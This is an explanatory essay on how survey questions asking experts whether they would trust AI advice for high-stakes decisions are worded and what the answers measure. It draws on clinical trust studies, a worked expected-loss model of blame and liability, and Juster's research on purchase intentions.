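# How experts judge whether to trust AI advice on high-stakes decisions, and what their answers measure

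## What a would-trust question asks

A would-trust question is a survey question about whether someone would trust, or rely on, an AI system for a stated kind of decision. When mistakes could have serious consequences, researchers and developers ask specialists this question to learn whether people who understand the work would let the system be used for it.

Suppose a cardiologist reads an AI system's recommendation to stop a patient's blood thinner five days before an operation. The patient could have a stroke without the drug, or bleed heavily during surgery if he keeps taking it. An evaluator then asks the cardiologist whether she would trust the system's advice for a decision of this kind. She can tick "yes", "yes, with oversight" or "no".

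In an invented panel of 100 specialists, suppose 18 answer "yes", 61 answer "yes, with oversight" and 21 answer "no". The 61 have given a conditional yes, which accepts reliance only if some condition holds, usually oversight. Depending on the result they wanted, evaluators could report that 79% would trust the system or that 82% would not trust it on its own. Both figures are correct, but neither shows how the specialists understood the question.

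### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Advice is a recommendation that someone is free to follow or ignore, so a system that cancels a prescription by itself is not giving advice. The stakes are the harm a decision causes if it turns out wrong, and they depend on who bears that harm and whether anyone can undo it.

Trust is harder to define, and papers on explainable AI (XAI) draw on different definitions. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022), a position paper, starts from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition from research on automation: trust is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) gives more space to an older definition from organisational research, by Roger Mayer,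 James Davis and David Schoorman (1995). They define trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable" to what somebody else does, based on an expectation about how the other will act and "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party".

That last clause matters for the panel. On a strict reading it shuts out the 61, whose willingness may last only as long as somebody is monitoring. Under Lee and See's definition the 61 may trust the system a good deal and still want a check, the way a surgeon trusts the theatre nurse and has the swabs counted anyway. Lee and See's version suits survey answers better, because it makes trust an attitude: the expectation that a system will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one could be harmed. (For the cardiologist, "harmed" needs some stretching. The patient has the stroke. She has the complaint, possibly the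 lawsuit, and the bad nights.)

A system's trustworthiness is how far it deserves trust for a given task, regardless of how anyone feels about it. Visser and colleagues point out that people often trust an untrustworthy model, and that not everyone will trust even the most trustworthy one. A would-trust rating therefore measures the panel's trust, and it is informative about the system only to the extent that the panel can tell a good system from a bad one.

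Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's advice. Experimenters can observe and measure it, for example by how far someone moves from a first estimate towards the advice. Reliance is appropriate when a person follows correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Following incorrect advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance.

Oversight here means review by a person who can change or reject the advice before it takes effect. Many writers use the word more loosely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between a human in the loop (approving each decision), on the loop (monitoring and stepping in for exceptions) and over the loop (setting objectives and looking at aggregate performance). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts batch review and AI-assisted oversight. Of these arrangements,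 only approval of each decision ensures that a person looks at the cardiologist's case before her patient stops taking the drug. Unreviewed reliance means acting on advice that nobody has checked first.

An expert can trust a system without relying on it, or the reverse. The cardiologist may think the system is excellent and never follow it, because she has made this decision a thousand times and trusts herself more. Visser and colleagues cite an old finding that operators left automation switched off when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. A junior doctor with twelve patients waiting and no senior colleague answering the phone may follow the system's dosing advice while half expecting it to be wrong, because his own guess would be worse.

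Scharowski and colleagues warn that a researcher who uses only questionnaires may wrongly conclude that people will rely on a system, while one who observes only behaviour may wrongly conclude that people trust it. Workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task also affect whether people rely on a system. They cite a 2003 experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

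In a more recent study of clinicians, lower trust in AI advice did not guarantee that they rejected it. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 fictional patients each, with an AI recommendation for every patient. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it on a seven-point scale. On average, they rated the wrong advice about 0.8 points lower than the right advice, but they still accepted it in 374 of 748 cases. They also rejected 112 of 680 correct recommendations. The averages don't show how often the same person distrusted a recommendation and accepted it anyway, and the participants came from a paid online panel whose members' licences the researchers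 did not verify.

### What the answer could report

So the cardiologist's tick might be about her attitude or about her behaviour. Even that is too coarse. When she ticks "yes", she could be reporting any of these:

- A belief about accuracy. She thinks the system gets cases like this one right, say, 19 times in 20. An evaluator can hold that against the system's actual record.
- A feeling. The recommendation left her at ease, and no record of errors could show that it didn't.
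- A forecast of her own conduct. With this advice on her screen on a busy Tuesday, she would follow it. Only a busy Tuesday can settle that.
- A view of what her colleagues should do. This is a norm, and she can hold it sincerely while breaking it herself.
- Approval of deployment. She thinks the hospital should switch the system on, which brings in cost, liability and how bad the present arrangements are. She might approve of it for the night shift and never open it herself.

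Interviews readily show the difference between what experts think should happen and what they expect to do themselves. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, 16 of 20 professionals held that an experienced clinician must oversee any decision that an AI tool advises. One GP in the same group expected to have a high level of trust in the tool, assuming it had passed clinical governance. He said of its output, "I don't double check it", because checking would defeat the purpose of having it. A would-trust question might record these views as "yes, with oversight" and "yes", though only the GP was describing what he would do.

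A nurse interviewed for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* said, "I only trust AI 50%". This could mean that the nurse thinks half of the AI's answers are right, gives its view half the weight, or is just uneasy. The nurse went on to describe still going through the reasoning, which is a clearer account of what they do than the percentage.

Survey totals hide the same mixture. *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making* (Alhazmi, 2025) surveyed 201 physicians in Saudi Arabia. Of these, 165 trusted AI recommendations strongly or partially, and 128 believed that AI will always require human oversight. Alhazmi reports these results separately, but at least 92 physicians must have given both answers. Only 52 had used AI in the previous year, so at least 113 of the 165 who trusted it could not have been describing their own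 recent use.

Two small surveys point in different directions on how much this matters in practice. In one, *Physicians’ acceptance of large language model–based clinical decision support tools* (Stalp, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 29 doctors in one German university department of gynaecology and obstetrics rated separate statements about a language-model tool for planning cancer treatment. Their apparent attitude to the tool depended on the statement. On a scale from 1 (no consent) to 7 (full consent), the median was 4 for general trust in its recommendations, 6 for using it regularly, 1 for adopting its recommendations without verifying them first, and 7 for mandatory human co-signature.

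In *Exploring the Role of AI in Managing Treatment Recommendations for Lymphedema*, Fabi, Egli and colleagues (2026) found a much narrower spread. Their 67 clinicians read ChatGPT's treatment plans for six fictional patients with chronic swelling of an arm or leg, then rated their trust in it, their willingness to use it and their willingness to recommend it for clinical decisions. The means were 5.9, 5.9 and 6.1 on a nine-point scale. Either the clinicians held the same view on all three matters, or they did not distinguish between the questions.

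The two surveys would be consistent if experts separate trust from use only loosely until someone mentions verification, and then separate them sharply. This may be the case, since the lowest median that Stalp and colleagues report is for the statement about skipping verification, and none of Fabi's three questions was about checking. The highest medians are weaker evidence, because the doctors also gave a median of 7 to statements unrelated to checking, such as one about building in current guidelines. The two surveys can't establish this explanation, because they involved different tools and scales and fewer than a hundred people combined.

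### How evaluators word it

Most of the recent examples come from medicine. Evaluators use would-trust items to rank models against each other, to gauge acceptance before a hospital adopts a tool, and to see how clinicians respond to single recommendations. Sometimes the item concerns the evaluation method itself. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), twenty clinicians helped write and validate scoring rubrics for an AI tool. When asked how much they would trust such a scoring system to evaluate a real clinical AI tool before deployment, they gave a median rating of 8 out of 10.

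Studies of trust differ in how they word the question, more than their shared use of the word "trust" suggests. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians ranked the answers of three AI models on 315 clinical cases. The core question was "which model's clinical decisions am I willing to adopt?" Before ranking, the physicians had to consider, among other things, whether they would adopt the recommendation directly, "without needing to extensively cross-reference literature". That comes close to asking whether they would rely on the advice without reviewing it.

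Yan and colleagues call the result "behavioral trust", which is a stretch, because the physicians only stated an intention and did not adopt any answer. The ranking format is also a problem. First places across the three models total exactly 315, one per case, so a physician who would have adopted none of the answers still had to rank one first. If that answer was wrong, the team counted it as over-reliance.

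Choudhury and colleagues asked "How much do you trust the AI-based recommendation?", which seems to measure an attitude, and "How likely are you to act upon the AI-based recommendation?", which seems to measure a forecast of behavior. They averaged the answers with a third item on transparency to get a single trust score. This was partly justified because answers to the three items were closely correlated. The study is useful because it also recorded whether participants accepted or rejected the advice, and kept that choice out of the average. The trust score alone would not have shown that participants accepted half of the wrong advice.

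*Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) has the plainest wording: "I would trust this response in a real medical context". But the researchers put that statement to patients, and asked medical professionals to rate clinical accuracy and two other qualities of the response instead. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, also didn't ask their 149 physicians a would-trust question. They regard the ability to trust information as correlated with accuracy but distinct from it, so they asked about source quality and verifiability as well as accuracy, clinical utility and completeness. The physicians agreed least on verifiability, with a kappa of 0.09 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so splitting trust into parts does not guarantee that experts can judge each part consistently.

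None of these evaluators gave experts the option to answer "yes, with oversight". Stalp and colleagues came close by asking about verification and co-signature in separate statements. Software developers surveyed for *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) described in their own words where they did or did not want AI involved, and the researchers then sorted the replies onto a five-level scale of autonomy.

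Surveys of the public come closer to the would-trust format, though their respondents are not experts. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* asked 524 people which way of reaching a complex diagnosis they would trust the most. Only 7.8% chose an AI diagnosis reviewed by a doctor, while 62.8% chose a doctor working alone. Because respondents had to pick the option they trusted most, someone who would happily accept an AI diagnosis with a doctor's review, but slightly prefers a doctor alone, is counted only as choosing the doctor. The survey behind Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* asked what people would allow AI to do. Of 5,154 American adults, 34% would let AI assist with hiring decisions without making the final call, and fewer than one in ten would let it make that call unsupervised. These answers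 show whether people approve of using AI this way, but not whether they would personally act on its advice.

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) provides the nearest match to the cardiologist's three boxes. In the study, 56 engineering students in Milan, 45 of them in computer science and engineering, each saw seven short videos and an AI system's answer to a question about each one. After each answer, they rated their trust and chose what they would do if they needed a similar video summarised: reject the AI's help, use it with verification, or delegate fully. They chose rejection in 29.1% of trials, verification in 58.7% and full delegation in 12.2%. The invented panel's answers split in similar proportions, but summarising a video of someone folding a blanket has much lower stakes than a decision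 about a stroke.

Participants still chose to verify in 37 of the 64 trials where they gave the top trust rating, so they often wanted a check even when their trust was high. Chiatti and colleagues also defined the middle option to mean that the user would check the output independently. "Yes, with oversight" doesn't specify who would check. The cardiologist may be thinking of herself, of a colleague who signs off after her, or of a committee that reviews error rates every three months.

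## How an expert arrives at the answer

If we set aside the question of who checks, the cardiologist can either follow the system's recommendation about the blood thinner or decide as she would have done without it. Her answer depends on how accurate she thinks the system is, how accurate she thinks she is, how much harm a mistake would do, who would take the blame, and what other cardiologists expect her to say. Nobody calculates this explicitly before answering. But because accuracy is only one consideration, a specialist can believe that an AI system is better than she is and still answer "no" without being confused.

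### A rule for yes or no

Let p be the share of cases like this one that she thinks the system gets right, q the share she thinks she gets right herself, and L the cost of an error. If she always follows the system, her expected loss per case is (1 − p)L. If she always decides alone, it is (1 − q)L. Relying on the system is better when

(1 − p)L < (1 − q)L

L appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves p > q. If her mistakes and the system's do equal harm, the comparison is the same whether that harm is a bruise or a death, so calling the decision "high-stakes" in a survey question does not affect it.

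Suppose p is 0.97, q is 0.94 and L is 1,000. In a thousand cases the system makes 30 errors and she makes 60. The expected loss per case is 30 if she follows the AI and 60 if she uses her own judgment, so she should follow the AI.

She may also face an extra loss, A, which she bears only when an error came from following the AI, such as a complaint or a hearing about why she let a computer decide. The expected loss with the AI is then (1 − p)(L + A). If A is 1,500, this is 0.03 × 2,500 = 75, while the expected loss from deciding alone is still 60. She therefore answers "no", even though she thinks the system makes half as many mistakes as she does. Her patients would be better off if she answered "yes", because they bear most of L and none of A.

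She relies on the system only if her error rate is more than 1 + A/L times the system's. Here that threshold is 2.5, and her error rate is only twice the system's. She would rely on the system if its accuracy rose above 97.6% or if A fell below 1,000.

The rule is crude because it compares always following the system with always ignoring it, whereas a cardiologist reads each recommendation and follows some of them. If she is good at spotting the bad ones, she can do better than either. The rule also doesn't cover "yes, with oversight", the answer 61 panellists gave, because it leaves out the errors a reviewer would catch and the time the review would take.

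It probably also counts A too often. She would have made some of the system's 30 errors anyway. If there are ten such errors and nobody blames the AI for them, her expected loss with the AI falls from 75 to 60 and the two options tie.

### The system's accuracy and her own

Both p and q are beliefs, and first impressions can keep affecting them. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, describes a 2016 experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, who told participants that an automated system was either more or less reliable than it was. As people used the system, their estimates moved towards the true figure but didn't reach it. A specialist who has heard from colleagues that a system is poor may still underrate it after months of good advice.

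In 1992, Lee and Moray proposed that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job by hand. Trust minus self-confidence is roughly p minus q, but with attitudes instead of accuracies. Patton's dissertation tested the idea in three experiments.

In the first study, 155 undergraduates dispatched trucks on a screen as they filled up, while also matching barcodes. An alert that was right about 86% of the time told them when a truck was full. After trying the job with and without the alert, they chose whether to have it on, once for an easy version of the task and once for a hard one. Students who never switched it on had much more self-confidence than trust in the alert. The gap was smaller among those who used it once and smallest among those who used it both times. These differences were statistically significant (Kruskal-Wallis test, K(2) = 19.33).

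The second experiment gave weaker support. Fifty people recruited online had to find one hostile ship among up to 20, and they got 43% of trials right with an automated aid and 26% without it. Trust minus self-confidence correlated with use of the aid at 0.27, which just missed statistical significance. Patton generously counts this as support.

The third experiment used a similar ship task with 86 people and produced a significant correlation of 0.32, which accounts for about 10% of the variation in how often people used the aid. The correlation for self-confidence alone was nearly as strong, at −0.28. For trust alone it was 0.12, about as weak as in the earlier experiments that Patton reviewed.

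This is a problem for would-trust questions, which ask about the system but not about the respondent's confidence in herself. But the experiments can't establish that either trust in the system or self-confidence caused the choice. Patton collected the ratings after participants had chosen, to avoid prompting them to think about trust beforehand. Someone who has just turned an aid off may report less trust in it to be consistent with that choice.

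Asking people to compare themselves with the automation directly didn't predict their use of it any better. Participants in the third experiment also rated how far they agreed that the automation outperformed them, and how far they agreed that they outperformed it. Their combined answers correlated with use at 0.24, slightly less than the difference between their separate ratings of the automation and themselves did.

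Self-confidence can also be a poor guide to q. When the barcodes in the first experiment got harder, accuracy fell from 93% to 81% at matching them and from 63% to 57% at dispatching trucks, but self-confidence barely changed. In the second experiment, how well people did unaided had essentially no relation to how often they used the aid (r = 0.007), so those who most needed help didn't use it more.

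Patton discusses one contrary result. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) studied an aid that was always present, and found that trust affected how much people relied on it but self-confidence did not. Patton attributes this to a difference between choosing to switch a system on and choosing to agree with advice that is already there. If that's right, the cardiologist's answer could depend on whether she imagines opening the system herself or finding its recommendation in the patient's notes.

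### What a mistake would cost

L cancels out only if her mistakes and the system's are equally bad. With a blood thinner, one kind of mistake can cause a stroke and the other a bleed. Suppose we assign a loss of 3,000 to a stroke and 500 to a bleed. If 20 of the system's 30 errors lead to strokes and 10 to bleeds, its expected loss is 65 per case. If 10 of her 60 errors lead to strokes and 50 to bleeds, hers is 55. She is right to prefer her own judgement even though she makes twice as many errors, and her preference doesn't depend on concern about blame. An evaluator who had asked her only about accuracy might well attribute her "no" to vanity.

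The stakes also affect her answer through A, because the rule depends on the ratio of A to L. If L doubled to 2,000 and A stayed at 1,500, the expected loss would be 105 with the AI and 120 without, so she would switch to "yes". In practice A probably rises with L, since people rarely sue over minor injuries. Higher stakes could therefore move her answer in either direction. Patton's experiments don't show which, because participants who misidentified a ship only got a lower score.

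### Who would take the blame

The worked case assumes that blame falls on the doctor who follows the AI. Studies of how people judge doctors mostly suggest the reverse.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked American adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times higher, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. The analysis included 1,356 people after exclusions, mostly for failed comprehension checks. Their average ratings were 5.77 for accepting the standard dose and 5.09 for accepting the higher one, compared with 4.55 for rejecting the higher dose and 3.87 for rejecting the standard one. In these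 scenarios the doctor had either accepted bad advice or rejected good advice, so participants judged overreliance less harshly than underreliance.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the study with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. All three groups again thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. The physicians' average ratings were 6.03 for accepting and 5.31 for rejecting. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, accepting and rejecting were rated about equally reasonable. The American preference for accepting standard advice fell from 1.9 points in the earlier study to 0.7, so the size of the effect is unreliable.

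Neither study included a doctor who had no AI, which is the comparison A needs. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that did. More than 1,300 adults acted as jurors in cases against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. In the case of a missed brain bleed, just over 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. On these numbers, jurors are no more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist and the AI make the same mistake than when there is no AI, but they are much more likely to do so when she makes a mistake against the AI's advice.

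The rule can include that extra loss. Suppose again that the cardiologist and the system share ten errors per thousand cases. Her other 50 errors then come from overruling correct advice. If each of those brings an extra loss of 1,500, her expected loss from using her own judgment rises from 60 to 135. The expected loss from following the AI is still 75, so she should now answer "yes", even though her beliefs about accuracy haven't changed.

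*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a decision-maker who suffers an additional loss when she goes against a recommendation and is wrong. She follows recommendations more often as that loss grows, and can end up following some that her own information should have led her to reject.

A doctor might also avoid the problem by not consulting the system at all. Dai and Singh (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, model that choice for a physician who earns money from using an AI system but may face greater liability if she ignores its advice. She may consult it when she is already nearly certain what to do, since it will probably agree with her, and avoid it in less certain cases where it could have helped. Greater accuracy can make her less willing to use it on some patients, because overruling a more accurate system exposes her to more liability.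 This suggests that doctors won't necessarily say yes to a more accurate system more often, though the result is theoretical and depends on the payment and liability rules that Dai and Singh assume.

The law is unsettled. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that a clinician may be liable for following a wrong AI recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. It also cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims naming AI use as a possible factor.

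The cardiologist's answer depends on the blame she expects, which none of these experiments measured. She may never have seen a mock-jury study. If a lawyer at last year's training day told her never to let a computer decide, her A could be enormous regardless of what a real jury would do.

### What colleagues would think

Yang, Dai and colleagues tested how clinicians judge a physician who uses generative AI (*Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025). They asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to read about a physician who starts a patient with diabetes on a new drug. Each clinician read one of three versions, chosen at random, in which the physician used no AI, used generative AI as an extra check on the decision, or used it as the main tool for making the decision. The clinicians then rated the physician from 1 to 7.

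| Average rating | No AI | AI as a check | AI as main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Overall competence | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |

All three physicians recommended the same drug. The skill score included a rating of how appropriate that recommendation was, so the clinicians were partly marking down an identical prescription because of how the physician had arrived at it. They rated how much generative AI could help ensure an accurate assessment at 4.30 out of 7, a little above the midpoint, and rated a version customised for Johns Hopkins at 4.96, so they weren't hostile to the technology in general.

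Physicians who use AI as the main tool face a large penalty of more than two points on a seven-point scale. The penalty may be smaller between people who know each other, because these clinicians knew almost nothing about the physician except how he or she had made one decision. The participants were also volunteers from a single health system, and another 123 people started the survey but didn't finish it.

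Yang and colleagues didn't ask the clinicians whether they themselves would trust AI advice. But a cardiologist who suspects that her colleagues think this way has a reason to answer cautiously, particularly if the evaluator will publish the panel's names. She might see "Yes, with oversight" as the respectable choice, although the experiment doesn't quite show that it is. In the middle version, the AI was checking the physician, whereas she would be asking for a person to check the AI.

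Fear of embarrassment can also push people towards AI. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, so the evidence is about students rather than experts at work. The students thought aloud while comparing human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. Some explanations were deliberately wrong, and some had missing or swapped authorship labels.

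The students trusted human teachers more but said they relied on AI more. One didn't want to bother the teaching assistants. Another admitted to using AI "way more than I probably should", because nobody would be watching or judging. A third called AI terrible at maths but still used it when stuck at two in the morning.

Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance are driven by separate factors that "operate orthogonally", but eight interviews are limited evidence for that claim. They also relied on the students' accounts of their own habits and didn't observe how often anyone used AI. The students' reasons are still useful because they suggest that concern about reputation can encourage AI use as well as discourage it. Students could ask the AI privately and avoid the embarrassment of asking a person, whereas colleagues could see the physician's AI use in the Johns Hopkins experiment.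 The same cardiologist might therefore avoid the system on a ward round but consult it alone at night.

### Which inputs concern the system

Of these inputs, only p is directly about the system, and even p is the cardiologist's belief about it. How much harm an error does depends partly on the system, since some systems make worse kinds of mistakes than others, and partly on the decision. Her own accuracy, the blame she expects and her colleagues' opinion depend on her and where she works, so she could give a different answer about the same software if she moved to another hospital.

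So the 21 panellists who answered "no" may have had different reasons. One might think the system is right 90% of the time and she is right 94% of the time. Another might be the cardiologist in the worked case, who thinks the system is excellent but expects to be left to take the blame if it fails. Developers who read both answers as complaints about accuracy would try to improve the model. That could change the first panellist's answer, and the second's too if they raised its accuracy above 97.6%. But the second would also change her answer if her hospital credibly promised to support doctors who follow the system, with no change to the model.

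## Writing the question and its answer options

A question writer can't make those two panellists agree, since one doubts the system's accuracy and the other expects to take the blame, but the writer can at least make sure they answer the same question. "Would you trust an AI system's advice on high-stakes medical decisions?" is too vague for that because it doesn't specify the system. One cardiologist may picture a chatbot that drafts treatment plans, while another thinks of the software that has been reading heart traces on her ward for years, and the evaluator then counts their answers as if they were about the same system.

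### Choosing the words

The writer has to settle which decision the question is about, who makes it, what the alternative is, what an error would cost, and which verb to use. For the patient on a blood thinner, the choices might look like this:

| Choice | Vague wording | Better wording | What the change removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decision | "high-stakes medical decisions" | "when to stop a patient's blood thinner before an operation" | Answers about other decisions and other kinds of AI |
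| Whose decision | "Should doctors trust its advice?" | "Would you, as the cardiologist responsible for this patient…" | Opinions about what colleagues ought to do |
| Compared with what | No alternative | "…instead of your own plan" | Private guesses about the alternative |
| Cost of an error | "where mistakes could be serious" | "Stopping too early could cause a stroke; stopping too late could cause heavy bleeding in surgery" | Private guesses about what might go wrong |
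| Which verb | "trust" | "act on the recommendation and tell the patient to stop the drug five days before" | Feelings about the system that lead to no action |

A person's attitudes to a single decision, a type of AI and AI in general can differ, and Visser and colleagues advise researchers to distinguish between them. A question about "AI in medicine" combines all three.

The question should compare the system with the alternative the respondent would have without it. If the hospital wants the system for the night shift, the right comparison is probably a tired junior doctor working alone. If the question leaves this out, a cardiologist may instead compare the system with herself, rested and working during the day.

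The writer should state the harm each possible error could cause. In a question about when to stop a blood thinner, mentioning only the risk of stroke gives the expert a reason to reject any advice to stop early, while mentioning only the risk of bleeding gives her a reason to accept it.

The verb is harder to choose. "Trust" suits an evaluator who wants to measure an attitude and will report it as one. "Rely on" sounds more like behaviour, but people can take it to mean either following the advice or only considering it. Visser and colleagues describe reliance as a decision or action that takes the AI's recommendation into consideration. By that definition, a cardiologist who considers the advice and rejects it has still relied on it. "Act on" is clearer, especially if the item spells out the action.

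Even asking whether the expert would "act on" the advice doesn't measure her reliance on it if she already agrees with the system. If she would have stopped the drug five days before surgery anyway, she will say she'd act on advice to do so. The item should describe a disagreement, in which she had planned to stop the drug two days before surgery and the system recommends five.

Because the question is so precise, the answer covers only one kind of patient, and it would be rash to extend it to heart attacks. To assess AI advice across cardiology, an evaluator has to write several such items, covering a fair sample of the decisions cardiologists make.

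### Matching the question to the act

In the 1970s the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein tried to explain why people's attitudes often predicted their behaviour poorly. They argued that researchers had been measuring attitudes to one thing and behaviour towards another. Any act involves an action, a target, a context and a time. According to what is now called the principle of compatibility, answers to a question predict an act best when the question specifies the same four elements at the same level of detail.

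Suppose a hospital wants to know how often its cardiologists will follow (action) an AI system's advice on blood thinners (target) on the surgical ward, without anyone checking it first (context), over the next three months (time). "Do you trust AI?" specifies no action, context or time, and its target is broad enough to include a phone's autocorrect. If the answers have little to do with what the cardiologists later do, that isn't evidence of dishonesty, because the hospital asked about something else.

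General questions are useful for predicting general patterns of behaviour. A cardiologist's attitude to AI as a whole should predict how much she uses it across dozens of tasks in a year better than it predicts whether she follows a single recommendation.

### How wording changed the answers of car buyers

Some of the most useful evidence on wording comes from surveys about buying cars and refrigerators. In April 1958 the economist Thomas Juster sent questionnaires to about 33,000 households that subscribed to Consumers Union, an American product-testing organisation. He split them at random into five groups and asked each group a different question about what it intended to buy (Juster 1964, *Anticipations and Purchases*). Six months later, about 20,000 households reported what they had bought.

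Juster (1964), in *Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, a chapter of the same book, gives the results for cars:

| Intention that the household reported | Share who bought a car within six months |
|---|---|
| To buy within six months | 57.7% |
| Definitely to buy within twelve months | 56.6% |
| To buy within twelve months, if income is as expected | 46.1% |
| To buy within twelve months | 39.0% |
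| Definitely, probably or possibly to buy within twelve months | 34.9% |

In one group of households, 8.1% said they definitely intended to buy a car, and 31.0% said they definitely, probably or possibly intended to. Treating the weaker answers as a yes nearly quadrupled the number of households counted as intending to buy, but the share of them who bought a car fell from 56.6% to 34.9%.

Juster's explanation is that each household has some probability of buying, and answers "yes" if that probability is above the minimum implied by the question's wording. Suppose three cardiologists would follow the system's advice in 90%, 60% and 30% of cases. If "Would you definitely follow it?" implies a minimum of 80%, only the first says yes, and she follows the advice 90% of the time. If "Might you follow it?" implies a minimum of 20%, all three say yes, and on average they follow it 60% of the time.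 Changing the wording triples the share of yes answers and lowers the average follow-through among those who say yes by a third, without changing what any of the cardiologists would do.

People also disagree about C. Juster notes that some people say they plan to buy a car when they have thought about it and might, while others mean that they have worked out next year's budget and visited showrooms. So two cardiologists who would both follow the advice 60% of the time could give opposite answers to "Would you trust it?"

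A "no" is no tidier. Let p be the share of households that say yes, r the share of those that buy, and s the share of the rest that buy. The overall purchase rate, x, is then

x = rp + s(1 − p)

Overall, 19.1% of households bought a car. With the broad wording, 31.0% said they intended to buy; 34.9% of them did, as did about 12% of the rest. With "definitely", 8.1% said they intended to buy; 56.6% of them did, as did about 16% of the rest. Households that definitely intended to buy made only 24% of the purchases. Similarly, the 21 panellists who answered "no" may include people who would follow the system fairly often but thought "trust" meant more than that.

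The period named in the question also made a difference. Of the households that intended to buy a car within six months, 57.7% bought one in that time, compared with 39.0% of those that intended to buy within twelve months. This looks like an example of the compatibility principle, because the six-month question covered the same period as the count of purchases. Another possible explanation is that households that gave the nearer date were simply keener to buy. Juster tested this by looking at purchases in the following six months. If people meant the date literally, those who intended to buy within six months should have bought less in that later period than those who intended to buy within twelve.

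With cars they did, at 15.0% against 19.7%, and Juster suggests that many of the later buyers were waiting for new models. With televisions the result was reversed, at 26.4% against 18.2%. Across all thirteen products, 24 of the 35 differences large enough to count fitted the idea that the deadline sorts people by how likely they are to buy at all. An evaluator should still specify a time period in the question, but can't assume that respondents will take it literally.

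### Choosing the answer format

A yes-or-no question is quick to answer and forces a decision. It suits an evaluator who also faces a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to switch the system on. It has the weakness Juster found, because a cardiologist who would follow the advice 55% of the time and one who would follow it 95% of the time can give the same answer.

A third option, "yes, with oversight", gives cautious people an answer that fits them better, but it will also attract people who would otherwise have picked "yes" or "no". In experiments in the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser gave random halves of a sample a question with and without a middle position. Many more people chose the middle position when it was offered than volunteered it when it wasn't. If the evaluator of the invented panel had left out the third option, the 61 people who chose it would have had to choose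 between "yes" and "no", and the share of "yes" answers could have been anywhere from 18% to 79%.

The label on a middle option can draw people to it. *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (Juster, 1966) describes a trial in which 192 households in a Detroit suburb rated their chance of buying various products from 0 to 10. Most points had verbal labels such as "somewhat better than even chance". Only the midpoint had a number in its label, "50-50", and answers clustered there. For the next survey Juster gave every point both a phrase and odds, so that 5 became "fairly good possibility (5 in 10)", and answers no longer clustered at the midpoint. When 451 households rated their chance of buying a car within a year, 10 chose 4, 9 chose 5 and 12 chose 6.

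The relabelling may not explain the whole difference. The Detroit households weren't a random sample, some interviewers there had suggested fifty-fifty to people who hesitated, and the second survey also gave people practice with the scale. Still, an evaluator who finds that 61 people chose the middle option should consider whether they did so because one of the other two sounded reckless and the other obstructive.

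The third box has a deeper problem, which is that "Yes, with oversight" is agreement to a different act rather than a weaker yes. A cardiologist can be certain that she'd follow the advice after a pharmacist had checked it, and equally certain that she wouldn't otherwise. In Juster's 1958 survey, by contrast, the weaker answers did mark a weaker intention. About 27% of the households that would only "probably or possibly" buy a car bought one, compared with 57% of definite intenders and 12% of everyone else.

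The writer can deal with this by stating the condition, and Juster's figures suggest that doing so needn't make the answers worse at predicting what people do. For ten of the thirteen products, households that intended to buy "if income is as expected" bought more often than households whose question had no such condition. Perhaps the condition made them think about their budget before answering. Some of the ten differences are tiny, though (25.8% against 25.6% for air conditioners).

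A Likert scale, on which people rate their agreement with a statement from, say, 1 to 7, picks up finer differences. That makes it good for comparing two versions of a system on the same cases. But a rating of 5 doesn't show whether the person would accept the advice. In Choudhury's study, clinicians rated the wrong advice lower than the right advice but still accepted half of the wrong advice.

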